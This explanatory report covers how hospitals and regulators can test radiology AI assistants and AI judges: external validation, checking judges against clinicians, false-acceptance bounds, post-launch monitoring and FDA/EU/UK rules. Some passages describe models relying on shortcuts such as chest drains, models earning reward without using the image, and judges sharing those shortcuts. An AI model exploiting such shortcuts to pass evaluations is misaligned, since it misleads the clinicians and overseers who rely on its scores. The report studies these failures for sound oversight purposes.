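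A buyer also needs to know where the testing took place. According to *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, the summaries for only 127 of 691 devices gave the locations of the test sites. Among those devices, the median number of sites was four. Fewer than half of the summaries gave a sample size, and the median was 300.

Published studies fill only some of the gaps. Walston and colleagues found 545 studies that tested 252 commercial radiology products on external patients. Only 77 reported both the number of patients in each sex, age or ethnic group and the product's results for those groups. Newer studies were no more likely to report results by group, and sponsorship by the manufacturer made no clear difference.

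Few products have evidence of a benefit to patients. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 devices to registered trials, and only three of those trials had a primary outcome that mattered directly to patients, such as survival or serious illness. In radiology, three of 1,059 devices had a registered trial. The search relied on links in the FDA's summaries, so it would have missed any trial the summaries didn't link to. Companies may also have given the FDA evidence that isn't public, but a hospital can't use that to judge whether a product will work for its own patients.

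### Testing assistants at several sites

In *Auditing Medical Vision–Language Models on Chest Radiographs*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison of vision-language assistants across hospitals. They tested MedGemma, CheXagent and LLaVA-Med on X-rays from US intensive-care patients, US outpatients and a Spanish hospital. The models gave more than 345,000 answers about six findings.

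For the two main models, MedGemma and CheXagent, the researchers made 36 comparisons of error rates between institutions. The rate of false alarms differed significantly in 23 and the rate of missed findings in 24. The two models shared only about a third of these differences, even though they received the same images. A hospital therefore can't assume that two models' error rates will change in the same way between sites.

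Some of the differences may come from the labels. Each collection used its own software or rules to turn reports into labels, and findings in the intensive-care collection often had no definite label. Yu, Wang and colleagues therefore describe their results as agreement with each institution's labels rather than as clinical accuracy.

They also tested how well a hospital could estimate a model's reliability from 25 to 200 local labels. One simple method combines the local results with a small amount of information from elsewhere. If *y* of *n* local answers are correct, the estimate is

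$$\hat{P} = \frac{y+\alpha}{n+\alpha+\beta},$$

where α and β act like earlier correct and incorrect answers. If six of ten local answers are correct and the information from elsewhere counts as eight correct answers and two incorrect ones, the estimate is (6 + 8) / (10 + 10) = 70%.

This method had an average Brier score of 0.0853. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. A method that used only local labels scored almost the same (0.0855), while a procedure that chose among seven methods for each hospital did worse (0.1083). The simple method's 95% intervals contained the true count only 87% of the time, so a hospital should treat such intervals as too narrow.

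Report-writing systems have had fewer external tests. *Longitudinal Report Generation for Multimodal Brain MRI* (2026) tested a system called BrainDiff on 800 pairs of scans from an independent group of hospitals. Its score for matching the clinical content of the reference report fell about 9%, from 0.384 to 0.351. On the original test data, BrainDiff scored 0.322 when given the patient's earlier report but no images. Most of the score therefore didn't require the images, so a small fall at a new site could hide a large loss in the part that did. A team that tests such a system elsewhere should repeat the text-only run there.

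ReXGradient is the largest private test set for chest X-ray reports. *ReXrank* (2024), which describes a public leaderboard, says the set contains 10,000 studies from 7,004 patients at 67 US sites. Keeping the set private stops developers from training on its cases, but it doesn't guarantee that the hospitals are new to the model. *ReXGradient-160K* (2025) introduced a public companion set of 160,000 studies. The model in *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning* (2026) trained on 140,000 of these before its developers tested it on the private set. If the two sets share hospitals, that test shows how the model performs on new patients but not at new hospitals, so a buyer should ask for both lists of sites.

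The private set covers 67 sites but averages only about 150 studies per site. If 2% of patients have a pneumothorax, each site would have about three cases, far too few to show where a model fails. The set is better suited to measuring average performance.

A test set of mostly normal cases can also make a weak assistant look good. In IU-Xray, a public collection of mostly normal chest X-rays, Corbière and colleagues found that using the same normal report for every X-ray produced only 0.38 significant errors per report on average. None of the models they tested did better by a statistically clear margin. A test at a hospital with mostly healthy outpatients could give the same result, so the team should include enough abnormal cases to show whether the assistant does better than a fixed normal report.

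### Validating the judge at each hospital

A judge that compares reports with a reference may give the same draft different scores at two hospitals just because their radiologists write differently. In *Reporting Practice Matters*, Jeong, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this by having a language model rewrite reference reports in up to 12 ways. Some versions left out most normal findings, while others changed the structure, level of detail or terminology. Radiologists reviewed 480 pairs of original and rewritten reports and found a difference that could change treatment in only 1.2%.

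In one case, an assistant missed a small scar-like nodule but correctly described the lining of the lungs as normal. Its draft scored 0.833 on GREEN against the original reference, but 0 against the rewritten reference, which summarised the normal findings more briefly. With a pass mark of 0.8, the draft would have passed at one hospital and failed at another, although both references described the same patient.

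The style of the references can also change which assistant ranks first. Of the models Libra and CheXOne, Libra scored better under RadCliQ on the original references from one collection. After the rewrites, Libra was clearly ahead in two of the 12 comparisons, clearly behind in six, and tied in four. CRIMSON's scores changed least, partly because it ignores normal findings, but some rewrites still shifted them noticeably.

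Similar effects appear in tests at real hospitals. *From Prompt Optimization to Multi-Dimensional Credibility Evaluation* (2025) found that language models scored lower on 1,009 liver MRI reports from a second centre than on reports from the first. At the second centre, Kimi-K2 scored between 0.615 and 0.673 with the original prompts. A prompt adapted to that centre's terminology, with no example reports, raised its score to 0.703, so at least part of the drop came from vocabulary.

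The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* describes a related problem with ReXGradient, where many references have a detailed, fixed structure. It argues that RadGraph handles such references badly and that a score from an AI judge is more representative. This fits the results of Jeong and colleagues, but Harrison.Rad, the developer's own model, came first under the preferred judge, with 73.0%. A hospital should therefore choose its scorer before it sees any results.

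Jeong and colleagues recommend reference reports that follow local conventions when a hospital is considering an assistant. This makes the comparison fairer, but doesn't show whether the judge's verdicts are right. For that, the hospital has to compare them with those of its own clinicians:

1. Choose recent cases from the hospital, and give the judge the references and prompt it will receive in daily use.
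2. Ask two clinicians who did not write the references to read each image and mark the assistant's answer right or wrong. They should do this before seeing the reference or the judge's verdict, and a third clinician should settle disagreements.
3. Run the judge with its version, prompt and pass mark fixed.
4. Count the wrong answers it accepts and the right answers it rejects, separately for each important finding.
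5. Rewrite some references in another local style and check that the verdicts stay the same.

The clinicians should not have written the references themselves, because someone who missed a nodule in the original report may miss it again. None of the studies described here tested a judge in this way at a hospital that was about to adopt it, so hospitals have no published error rate to rely on instead.

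### How many wrong answers to test

The most important figure for a judge that screens reports is its false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers it approves. Suppose clinicians identify 60 wrong answers about pneumothorax and the judge rejects all of them. Its true false acceptance rate could still be above zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of no acceptances in 60 independent cases is (1 − *p*)<sup>60</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

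$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/60} = 0.049.$$

The hospital can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 5%. Dividing three by the number of cases gives a quick approximation of this bound, which is also 5% here. If the judge accepts some of the wrong answers, the bound is the rate at which it would have only a 5% chance of accepting that many or fewer.

| Wrong answers accepted, out of 60 | Observed rate | 95% upper bound | Cases needed to bring the bound down to 5% |
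|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 4.9% | 59 |
| 1 | 1.7% | 7.7% | 93 |
| 2 | 3.3% | 10.1% | 124 |
| 3 | 5.0% | 12.4% | 153 |

After three failures, the observed rate is 5%, but the true rate could be as high as 12.4%. If the assistant gives 400 wrong answers about pneumothorax in a year, the judge might approve about 50 of them at the higher rate, rather than 20 at the observed rate.

The last column is for planning. A team willing to tolerate three failures should decide in advance to test 153 wrong answers. It shouldn't start with 60 and add cases until the bound looks acceptable, because the extra chances to pass make the 95% figure too optimistic.

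The bound applies only to the kind of case in the sample. If five hospitals each contribute 12 wrong answers and the judge rejects all 60, the bound is 4.9% for the pooled sample but 22% for each hospital alone, so the judge could fail badly at one hospital without the team noticing.

If the assistant is wrong about pneumothorax in 10% of the selected cases, clinicians have to check about 600 answers to find 60 wrong ones. Planted errors are quicker to collect, but they may be easier for a judge to detect than the assistant's own mistakes, so the team should calculate the bound separately for each kind of error.

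### Monitoring after launch

A hospital's equipment, patients and software change after a device is launched. Windecker and colleagues point out that these changes can reduce the device's performance even at a hospital that supplied its training data. Problems can also take a long time to surface. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed the same 903 devices and found that 43 were recalled, a median of 458 days after authorisation.

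Recalls affected 2.6% of the devices with a reported clinical study and 7.8% of those without one. This doesn't show that better testing prevents recalls, because the devices differed in other ways. For example, recalls affected 12.1% of products that combined software with hardware and 2.1% of software-only products. The most common problems among recalled devices concerned how people used them, so monitoring should cover how staff use the assistant as well as its answers.

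A hospital can do some monitoring without labels by counting how often the assistant reports a finding. Suppose it normally reports a pneumothorax in 3% of 2,000 X-rays a month, or about 60. Random variation would usually produce between 45 and 75, so a month with 90 needs an explanation. The increase may reflect a real change in patients, and only a radiologist who re-reads some of the X-rays can tell. The hospital should also keep a count for each scanner and department, because a fault on one new machine may not noticeably change the total.

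Automatic checks on the images can catch other changes. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) describes a set of tools developed and tested with data from 39 centres in seven countries. Such tools may detect changes in incoming images, but they don't show whether the assistant's answers are still right.

Clinicians need to check the judge regularly. Suppose they review 60 wrong answers every quarter and investigate whenever the judge has accepted three or more. If its false acceptance rate rises to 10%, this rule has a 95% chance of triggering an investigation in any one quarter. If the rate stays at 2%, the rule triggers a false alarm in about 12% of quarters, or roughly once every two years.

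Known changes should trigger tests before they go live. Yu, Wang and colleagues propose measuring reliability again whenever the model, the institution or the way of asking questions changes. A hospital needs a few more triggers:

| Change | What it may affect | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New scanner or image-processing software | Contrast, sharpness and markers in the images | The assistant's accuracy and image swaps on images from the new system, and any judge that sees the image |
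| New reporting template | The references a judge receives and the earlier reports an assistant receives | The judge against clinicians, and the assistant's swaps with text attached |
| New version of the assistant, or a new prompt | Any of the assistant's answers | All the assistant's tests, and the judge on the new version's mistakes |
| New version of the judge | Any verdict, even at the same pass mark | The judge on saved answers that clinicians have already marked |
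| New department or patient group | Prevalence and how often a cue accompanies the disease | Accuracy in the groups where the cue misleads |

A new version of the assistant may make different mistakes, so the judge needs to be tested again. A judge that caught the old version's obvious errors could miss more plausible ones from the new version.

To check a version change, the hospital can keep a private set of cases that clinicians have already marked and run the old and new versions on it. If 30 of 500 answers change, clinicians need to look closely only at those 30. The hospital should replace some of the cases each year so that the set still resembles its current patients. It also needs the vendor to announce every update, since a model on the vendor's servers can change without the hospital noticing.

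### What the reporting standards require

Three checklists cover most studies a vendor might present. They list what researchers should disclose but do not set a minimum performance.

| Checklist | Type of study | Details a vetting team should look for |
|---|---|---|
| CLAIM | AI in medical imaging | Where the data came from, whether the split was by image, patient or institution, how the researchers set the reference standard, and results on external data |
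| STARD-AI | Diagnostic accuracy of AI | Which patients were eligible and where, whether the researchers fixed cut-offs in advance, and the numbers of right and wrong results |
| TRIPOD-LLM | Large language models in health care | The exact model version, the prompts and settings, and who assessed the outputs and how |

An assistant that reads X-rays and writes reports may fall under all three. A study that uses an AI judge should report the same details for the judge as for the assistant, including version, prompt and agreement with clinicians.

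The checklists are voluntary, and researchers often follow them only partly. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a review of AI for analysing deposits in the heart's arteries, cites an average compliance of 63% with CLAIM. A hospital can ask the vendor for a completed checklist with a page reference for each item, which makes missing information easy to find.

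## Meeting regulators' expectations

A company that wants to sell a clinical assistant for medical images has to satisfy medical-device regulators, whose rules are binding, unlike voluntary reporting checklists. Several regulators ask for evidence that shortcut tests can provide, though none yet requires such a test by name. A hospital can ask the vendor for the same evidence.

### When image software is a medical device

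US law exempts some clinical decision-support software from medical device regulation, but not software that analyses medical images. The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. In AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, the commentator Lotter expects little change for traditional imaging products, because anything that analyses images directly is still a device. The revision could matter for software that works from a radiologist's written findings. The FDA gives the example of a program that turns those findings into a proposed summary, with a specific diagnostic recommendation, for a professional to review and finalise.

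An assistant that reads X-rays is therefore a device, while a tool that only rewrites the radiologist's findings may not be. A vendor that sells both in one package should be able to say which parts the FDA has reviewed.

### What US applicants have to show

Most imaging AI reaches the US market through 510(k) clearance, which requires a company to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. A binding regulation (21 CFR 892.2070) sets further conditions for software that marks suspicious areas on an image. The company must test enough cases from important groups to estimate performance in each one. The regulation's examples include groups defined by "clinically relevant confounders" and by how the images were acquired.

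A chest drain is a confounder of this kind for pneumothorax. The hypothetical assistant that diagnoses pneumothorax by the presence of a drain would have a sensitivity of 100% in patients with a drain and 0% in those without, so reporting results separately for the two groups would reveal the shortcut.

The FDA's most detailed advice on testing is in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft guidance from January 2025. It asks companies to explain where their data came from, how they kept test data independent of development data, how well the data represent the intended patients and how the product performs in subgroups. It also asks them to look for bias at every stage, from data collection to monitoring. Under the guidance, bias includes a tendency to be systematically wrong because of limits in the training data, and a shortcut fits that description.

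The FDA does not appear to have finalised this guidance. Its copy is still marked "Draft – Not for Implementation", and *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported in October that AI was among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. A final version would still not be legally binding, but a company that ignored its recommendations would have to persuade reviewers that its own evidence was as good.

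The draft includes a sample model card (a short standard description of a model and its test results) and a sample public summary that contains a model card. If companies adopted the format, hospitals could learn more than they do from current summaries, most of which don't give the locations of the test sites.

Rules for updates are more developed. A company normally needs a new clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, but a predetermined change control plan lets it get certain changes approved in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the August 2025 version of guidance the agency finalized in December 2024. A plan has three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

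Suppose a company plans to retrain its assistant whenever a customer installs a new make of scanner. The new images might bring a new shortcut, for example if the new scanner is in the emergency department. The protocol could therefore require the retrained version to reach a minimum score on image-swap tests that use images from each scanner. A plan covers only changes the company foresaw, so it would not cover an unannounced update by the supplier of the underlying model.

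### Products the FDA has authorised

Few authorised products resemble a clinical assistant. MedTech Dive wrote in September 2026 that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. But Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, points to UpDoc in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). The FDA cleared UpDoc on 23 December 2025 for a narrow function under a clinician's supervision. UpDoc uses a language model for the conversation and a fixed protocol underneath, which may be why some observers don't count it.

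In imaging, the FDA has cleared two products that come closer to image-and-text assistants. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) describes software derived from a foundation model that finds and localises lung nodules, pneumothoraces and other abnormalities. Because its task is detection, the company can test it like an older classifier. Healthcare Dive describes the other product, a breast ultrasound tool from RadNet's subsidiary DeepHealth that combines image analysis with report drafting.

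Three products that draft chest X-ray or other radiology reports have only a breakthrough designation, which gives a company priority and closer contact with reviewers. It is not a clearance:

- Cognita Chest X-Ray, a vision-language model, in March 2026, according to Hall (2026), in *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation*.
- Aidoc's First Read, in June 2026, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026).
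- Harrison.ai's report-drafting software, in November 2026, according to the company's release, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026).

The FDA doesn't publish the evidence behind a designation, so hospitals see only what the company releases. For Cognita, this includes a preliminary finding that radiologists interpreted X-rays 18% more efficiently. That figure doesn't measure whether the model relies on shortcuts, because a fluent draft based on a chest drain could save as much time as one based on the lung.

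### What the FDA is considering for generative AI

On 18 August 2026 the FDA released a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It is not guidance, and the FDA states that it does not set out what evidence companies should submit. The comment period closed on 19 October with more than 500 submissions, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The law firm Covington warns in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that formal policy may be months or years away. It notes that the FDA accepted the first change control plans in 2020, years before Congress authorised them, so the agency's policy may appear first in its decisions on individual products.

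The FDA proposes to judge risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The law firm WSGR explains that risk also depends on the user. Software that only provides information can still be risky if its users can't check it, and the same output may carry a different risk for a specialist than for a generalist. A draft report should therefore rank as lower risk for a radiologist who will look at the X-ray than for an emergency doctor who may rely on the draft at night.

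Testing would have two stages, benchmarking and clinical confirmation. Benchmarking would cover safety, clinical proficiency and generalisability, with further tests for systems that plan and act on their own. Clinical confirmation could range from running the software on past cases to a prospective study. One option in between is shadow deployment, in which the software processes real patients' data but clinicians don't see its output. Companies would have to test the finished product as hospitals will use it, because good results for the underlying model would not be enough.

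Innolitics lists ten elements of the proposed benchmarking, and none is specifically about whether an answer depends on the image. The robustness element covers repeated runs, rephrased questions, changes in the order of the inputs and long conversations. An assistant that answered "yes" to every question about an X-ray would pass all four. A company could add image swaps under "clinical knowledge and task fidelity", but the list doesn't suggest them.

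The FDA also lists weaknesses of public benchmarks: models may have seen the questions in training, most models may already score near the top, and the cases may not represent real patients. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is considering whether independent organisations could maintain test sets. That would help with leaked questions, but models could still answer some questions from their wording, as they did on ReXVQA's private test set.

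### The European Union

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, software that provides information for diagnostic decisions is in at least class IIa, the second-lowest risk class. An independent assessor called a notified body therefore has to approve it before sale. The company must provide a clinical evaluation, show that the software performs reliably and repeatably, and monitor it after launch.

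Article 10 of the AI Act sets more specific requirements for training, validation and testing data, which must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. The data must also suit the place and setting where people will use the system, and the developer must check it for biases that could affect health. A developer whose pneumothorax cases all came from treated patients would struggle to meet these requirements for a system intended for an emergency department.

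Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers accuracy and robustness, and requires developers to state a system's accuracy in its instructions. It also covers feedback loops in systems that keep learning after launch. If radiologists sign an assistant's drafts with few changes and the developer trains on the signed reports, the assistant learns from its own uncorrected mistakes as if they were correct.

These two articles do not yet apply to medical devices. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 as the new starting date for AI in products covered by EU safety legislation, a year later than originally planned. The Act also exempts systems already on the market from these duties unless their design later changes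 significantly. A hospital that buys an assistant in 2027 therefore can't assume that the assistant meets Article 10.

Some of these duties may not apply even in 2028. According to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, the amendment allows the EU to limit the AI Act's application where medical-device law already has similar requirements for AI. The amendment also makes some bias testing easier. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that it extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. A team needs such data to compare error rates between ethnic groups.

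In June 2025, EU authorities published MDCG 2025-6, joint guidance on how the two laws apply together. A medical AI system counts as high-risk under the AI Act if it is a device that a notified body has to assess. A company can put the evidence for both laws in a single technical file. The guidance is not binding, and the amendment has since changed the dates it gives.

### The United Kingdom and international principles

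The UK has no separate law for medical AI. Its regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), is still considering what the rules should be, according to the agency's *Regulation of AI in healthcare*. For now, AI that qualifies as a device comes under the general Medical Devices Regulations 2002, with stronger monitoring duties in Great Britain since June 2025.

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare published its recommendations on 10 September 2026 (*Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*, 2026). They are advice to government, so companies have no new duties yet (MHRA, *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare*). The Commission's earlier call for evidence received 761 responses. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation*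 (2026) reports that 73% disagreed that the current framework is sufficient. People chose whether to respond, so the figure does not measure public opinion.

The MHRA, the FDA and Health Canada have also jointly identified principles for good machine learning practice, which AuntMinnie's *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update* mentions. The ten principles date from 2021, and an international forum of device regulators issued its own version in 2025. The 2021 principles are voluntary, but one of them describes the independence of test data better than most laws do. Under that principle, developers should consider every way training and test data might be linked, including shared patients, shared sites and how the images were acquired.

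The World Health Organization published guidance on large multimodal models, which include clinical assistants, in January 2024. The guidance has no legal force, but it recommends that governments require independent audits after release, with results broken down by characteristics such as age, race and disability.

### From requirement to test

| What the company should show | Basis and status in December 2026 | Test that supplies the evidence |
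|---|---|---|
| Results for groups defined by confounders and image acquisition | US regulation, binding for software that marks areas on images | Accuracy with and without each cue, and swaps within matched pairs |
| Test data independent of training data | FDA draft guidance and the joint principles, not binding | Tests at hospitals that supplied no training data |
| Performance in patient subgroups | FDA draft guidance, not binding | Sensitivity and specificity for each group, with enough cases in each |
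| A search for bias | FDA draft guidance; AI Act Article 10 from August 2028 | A list of cues, then edits that change one cue at a time |
| Data that suit the setting of use | AI Act Article 10 from August 2028 | External validation in different care settings |
| Accuracy and robustness | EU device law, binding; AI Act Article 15 from August 2028 | Text-only run, image swaps, false reports and missing images |
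| Safe planned changes | FDA final guidance, not binding | Old and new versions on saved cases and swaps |
| Monitoring after launch | EU and UK device law, binding | Regular review by clinicians, and counts of findings for each scanner |
| Independent adjudicators | FDA discussion paper, no legal status | The judge's verdicts against those of clinicians |
| Performance of clinician and assistant together | Joint principles, voluntary | A reader study |

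The last row requires testing people as well as software. In a reader study, radiologists interpret the same images with and without the assistant's drafts. To learn whether the radiologists would catch a shortcut, the team should include X-rays on which the cue misleads the assistant, such as one of a re-expanded lung with the drain still in place.

### Whether a judge's scores count as evidence

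Neither the binding rules described here nor the FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 settles whether a company may use an AI judge's scores to show that its product works. The clearest official statement is in the discussion paper, where the FDA says it would expect the experts who assess a product's answers to be independent of both the company and the developer of the underlying model. In a sentence quoted by Innolitics, the agency adds that these expectations "would still be applicable when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM."

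The FDA is therefore at least considering AI judges, but it has set no minimum accuracy for them. Innolitics reads the sentence as conditional permission and adds that a company must validate the judge against a sample marked by people. That condition is sensible, but it comes from Innolitics, which has been asking the FDA to accept such judges since 2024 and sells help building them.

Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that companies would choose their scoring rubrics, adjudicators and acceptance criteria in advance. For an AI judge, these choices should include its version, prompt and pass mark.

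Even a judge from an unrelated developer may have learned the same shortcut as the assistant and so make the same mistakes. An applicant should therefore also submit the judge's results on pairs where the cue and the disease support opposite answers.

Innolitics suggests that an applicant could have people annotate 1,000 reports instead of 10,000, then train an AI judge on them to label the rest. This would save a lot of work, but a judge trained on the applicant's own annotations is hardly independent of the applicant.

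The number that a judge reports can also mislead. If a share *e* of the assistant's answers is wrong, and the judge accepts a share *a* of wrong answers and rejects a share *r* of right ones, it reports an error rate of

$$R = e(1-a) + (1-e)\,r.$$

In this example, the judge accepts 40% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones.

| Invented figures, 1,000 answers each | First hospital | Second hospital |
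|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 100 | 200 |
| Wrong answers that the judge rejects | 60 | 120 |
| Right answers that the judge rejects | 45 | 40 |
| Error rate according to the judge | 10.5% | 16.0% |
| True error rate | 10.0% | 20.0% |

At the first hospital, the judge's figure is almost right only because its two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out. Between the two hospitals, the true error rate rises by 10 points but the judge's figure by only 5.5. A company that knows *a* and *r* can correct the figure with *e* = (*R* − *r*) / (1 − *a* − *r*), which gives 0.11 / 0.55 = 20% for the second hospital.

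The correction needs a good estimate of *a*. If clinicians measured it on 100 wrong answers, its margin of error is about 10 points, and the corrected error rate could be from 17% to 24%. The correction also assumes that *a* is the same at both hospitals. For a judge that relies on drains, *a* depends on how often drains mislead the assistant, so clinicians have to measure it again at each site.

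### Judges inside the product and judges used in training

Some products may include a judge that screens drafts before a radiologist sees them. The FDA hasn't addressed such judges specifically, but it proposes to assess "the final user-facing device, as configured". A screening judge affects what the user sees, so it is presumably part of that device. The company would then have to test the assistant and judge together and treat a new version of the judge as a change to the product. The company should also report the assistant's results without the judge, so that hospitals can tell how many errors the judge has to catch.

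It is less clear whether a judge that a hospital buys separately counts as a medical device. In the United States, a judge that examines patients' X-rays to check draft reports probably does, since it analyses medical images. A text-only judge is harder to classify because the FDA's example of summary software starts from a radiologist's findings, whereas this judge might start from another model's draft. A judge that a hospital uses only to compare products before buying one probably isn't a device, because it plays no part in patient care.

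The FDA also asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could help monitor products after launch. WSGR notes that the FDA asks how to evaluate the supervisory agent itself, but the FDA has not proposed an answer.

A reward model is used to train the assistant but isn't supplied to the hospital. Regulators assess the finished product, so none of the rules described here requires separate evidence about the reward model. The FDA has raised the idea of a voluntary file in which developers of foundation models could give it confidential information. Innolitics's list of the contents includes the model's architecture, the sources of its training data, known failures in health care and results by subgroup, but not the reward. In the EU, Article 10 of the AI Act covers the labelling of training data. A judge's scores might count as labels, but the Act doesn't mention them. A hospital that wants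 to know how much of the reward a model could get without the image will have to ask for this in the contract.

### The dispute over stricter rules

Patients who responded to an FDA request for comments on real-world performance wanted stronger reporting after launch, according to Healthcare Dive. The American College of Radiology wants the FDA to update its approval routes for generative AI (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*). Provider groups have lobbied to make developers responsible for safety and performance, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

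The providers are right that only a developer can inspect the training data and reward. But a developer can't easily discover that one hospital's ward machines store images with inverted colours, so making developers responsible would not remove the need for local tests.

Device makers mostly oppose new requirements. Their trade association, AdvaMed, argues that the FDA already has the powers it needs, and industry groups oppose monitoring rules that would apply to every product. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two scales of risk but warns that a framework that is too strict or too loose could delay patients' access and discourage investment. AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* describes an October 2025 petition that blames US rules for an "innovation gap" with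 Europe, but Europe's larger choice of products doesn't show that they work well.

Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has proposed a separate law for AI that academic medical centres build and use themselves. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, he thinks such systems should be neither regulated as commercial devices nor left unregulated. A hospital that built its own AI judge might fall under such a law.

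Innolitics wants the FDA to accept less evidence before launch in return for closer monitoring afterwards, an idea the agency has itself asked about. It argues that a study before launch tests one version of a model on one group of patients, and that the cost can bankrupt a company before it sells anything. This is a good argument when applied to faults that appear later, such as those caused by a supplier's update.

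Monitoring after launch is much less suited to shortcuts, because the model has usually learned them before launch. It finds them only if clinicians re-read images on which the cue misleads the model, and such images may be rare at any one hospital. Matched pairs can expose a known shortcut with a few thousand model answers about existing X-rays. Regulators could require this test before launch without also requiring a prospective trial, and most of the extra work would be for radiologists, who would have to check the labels.
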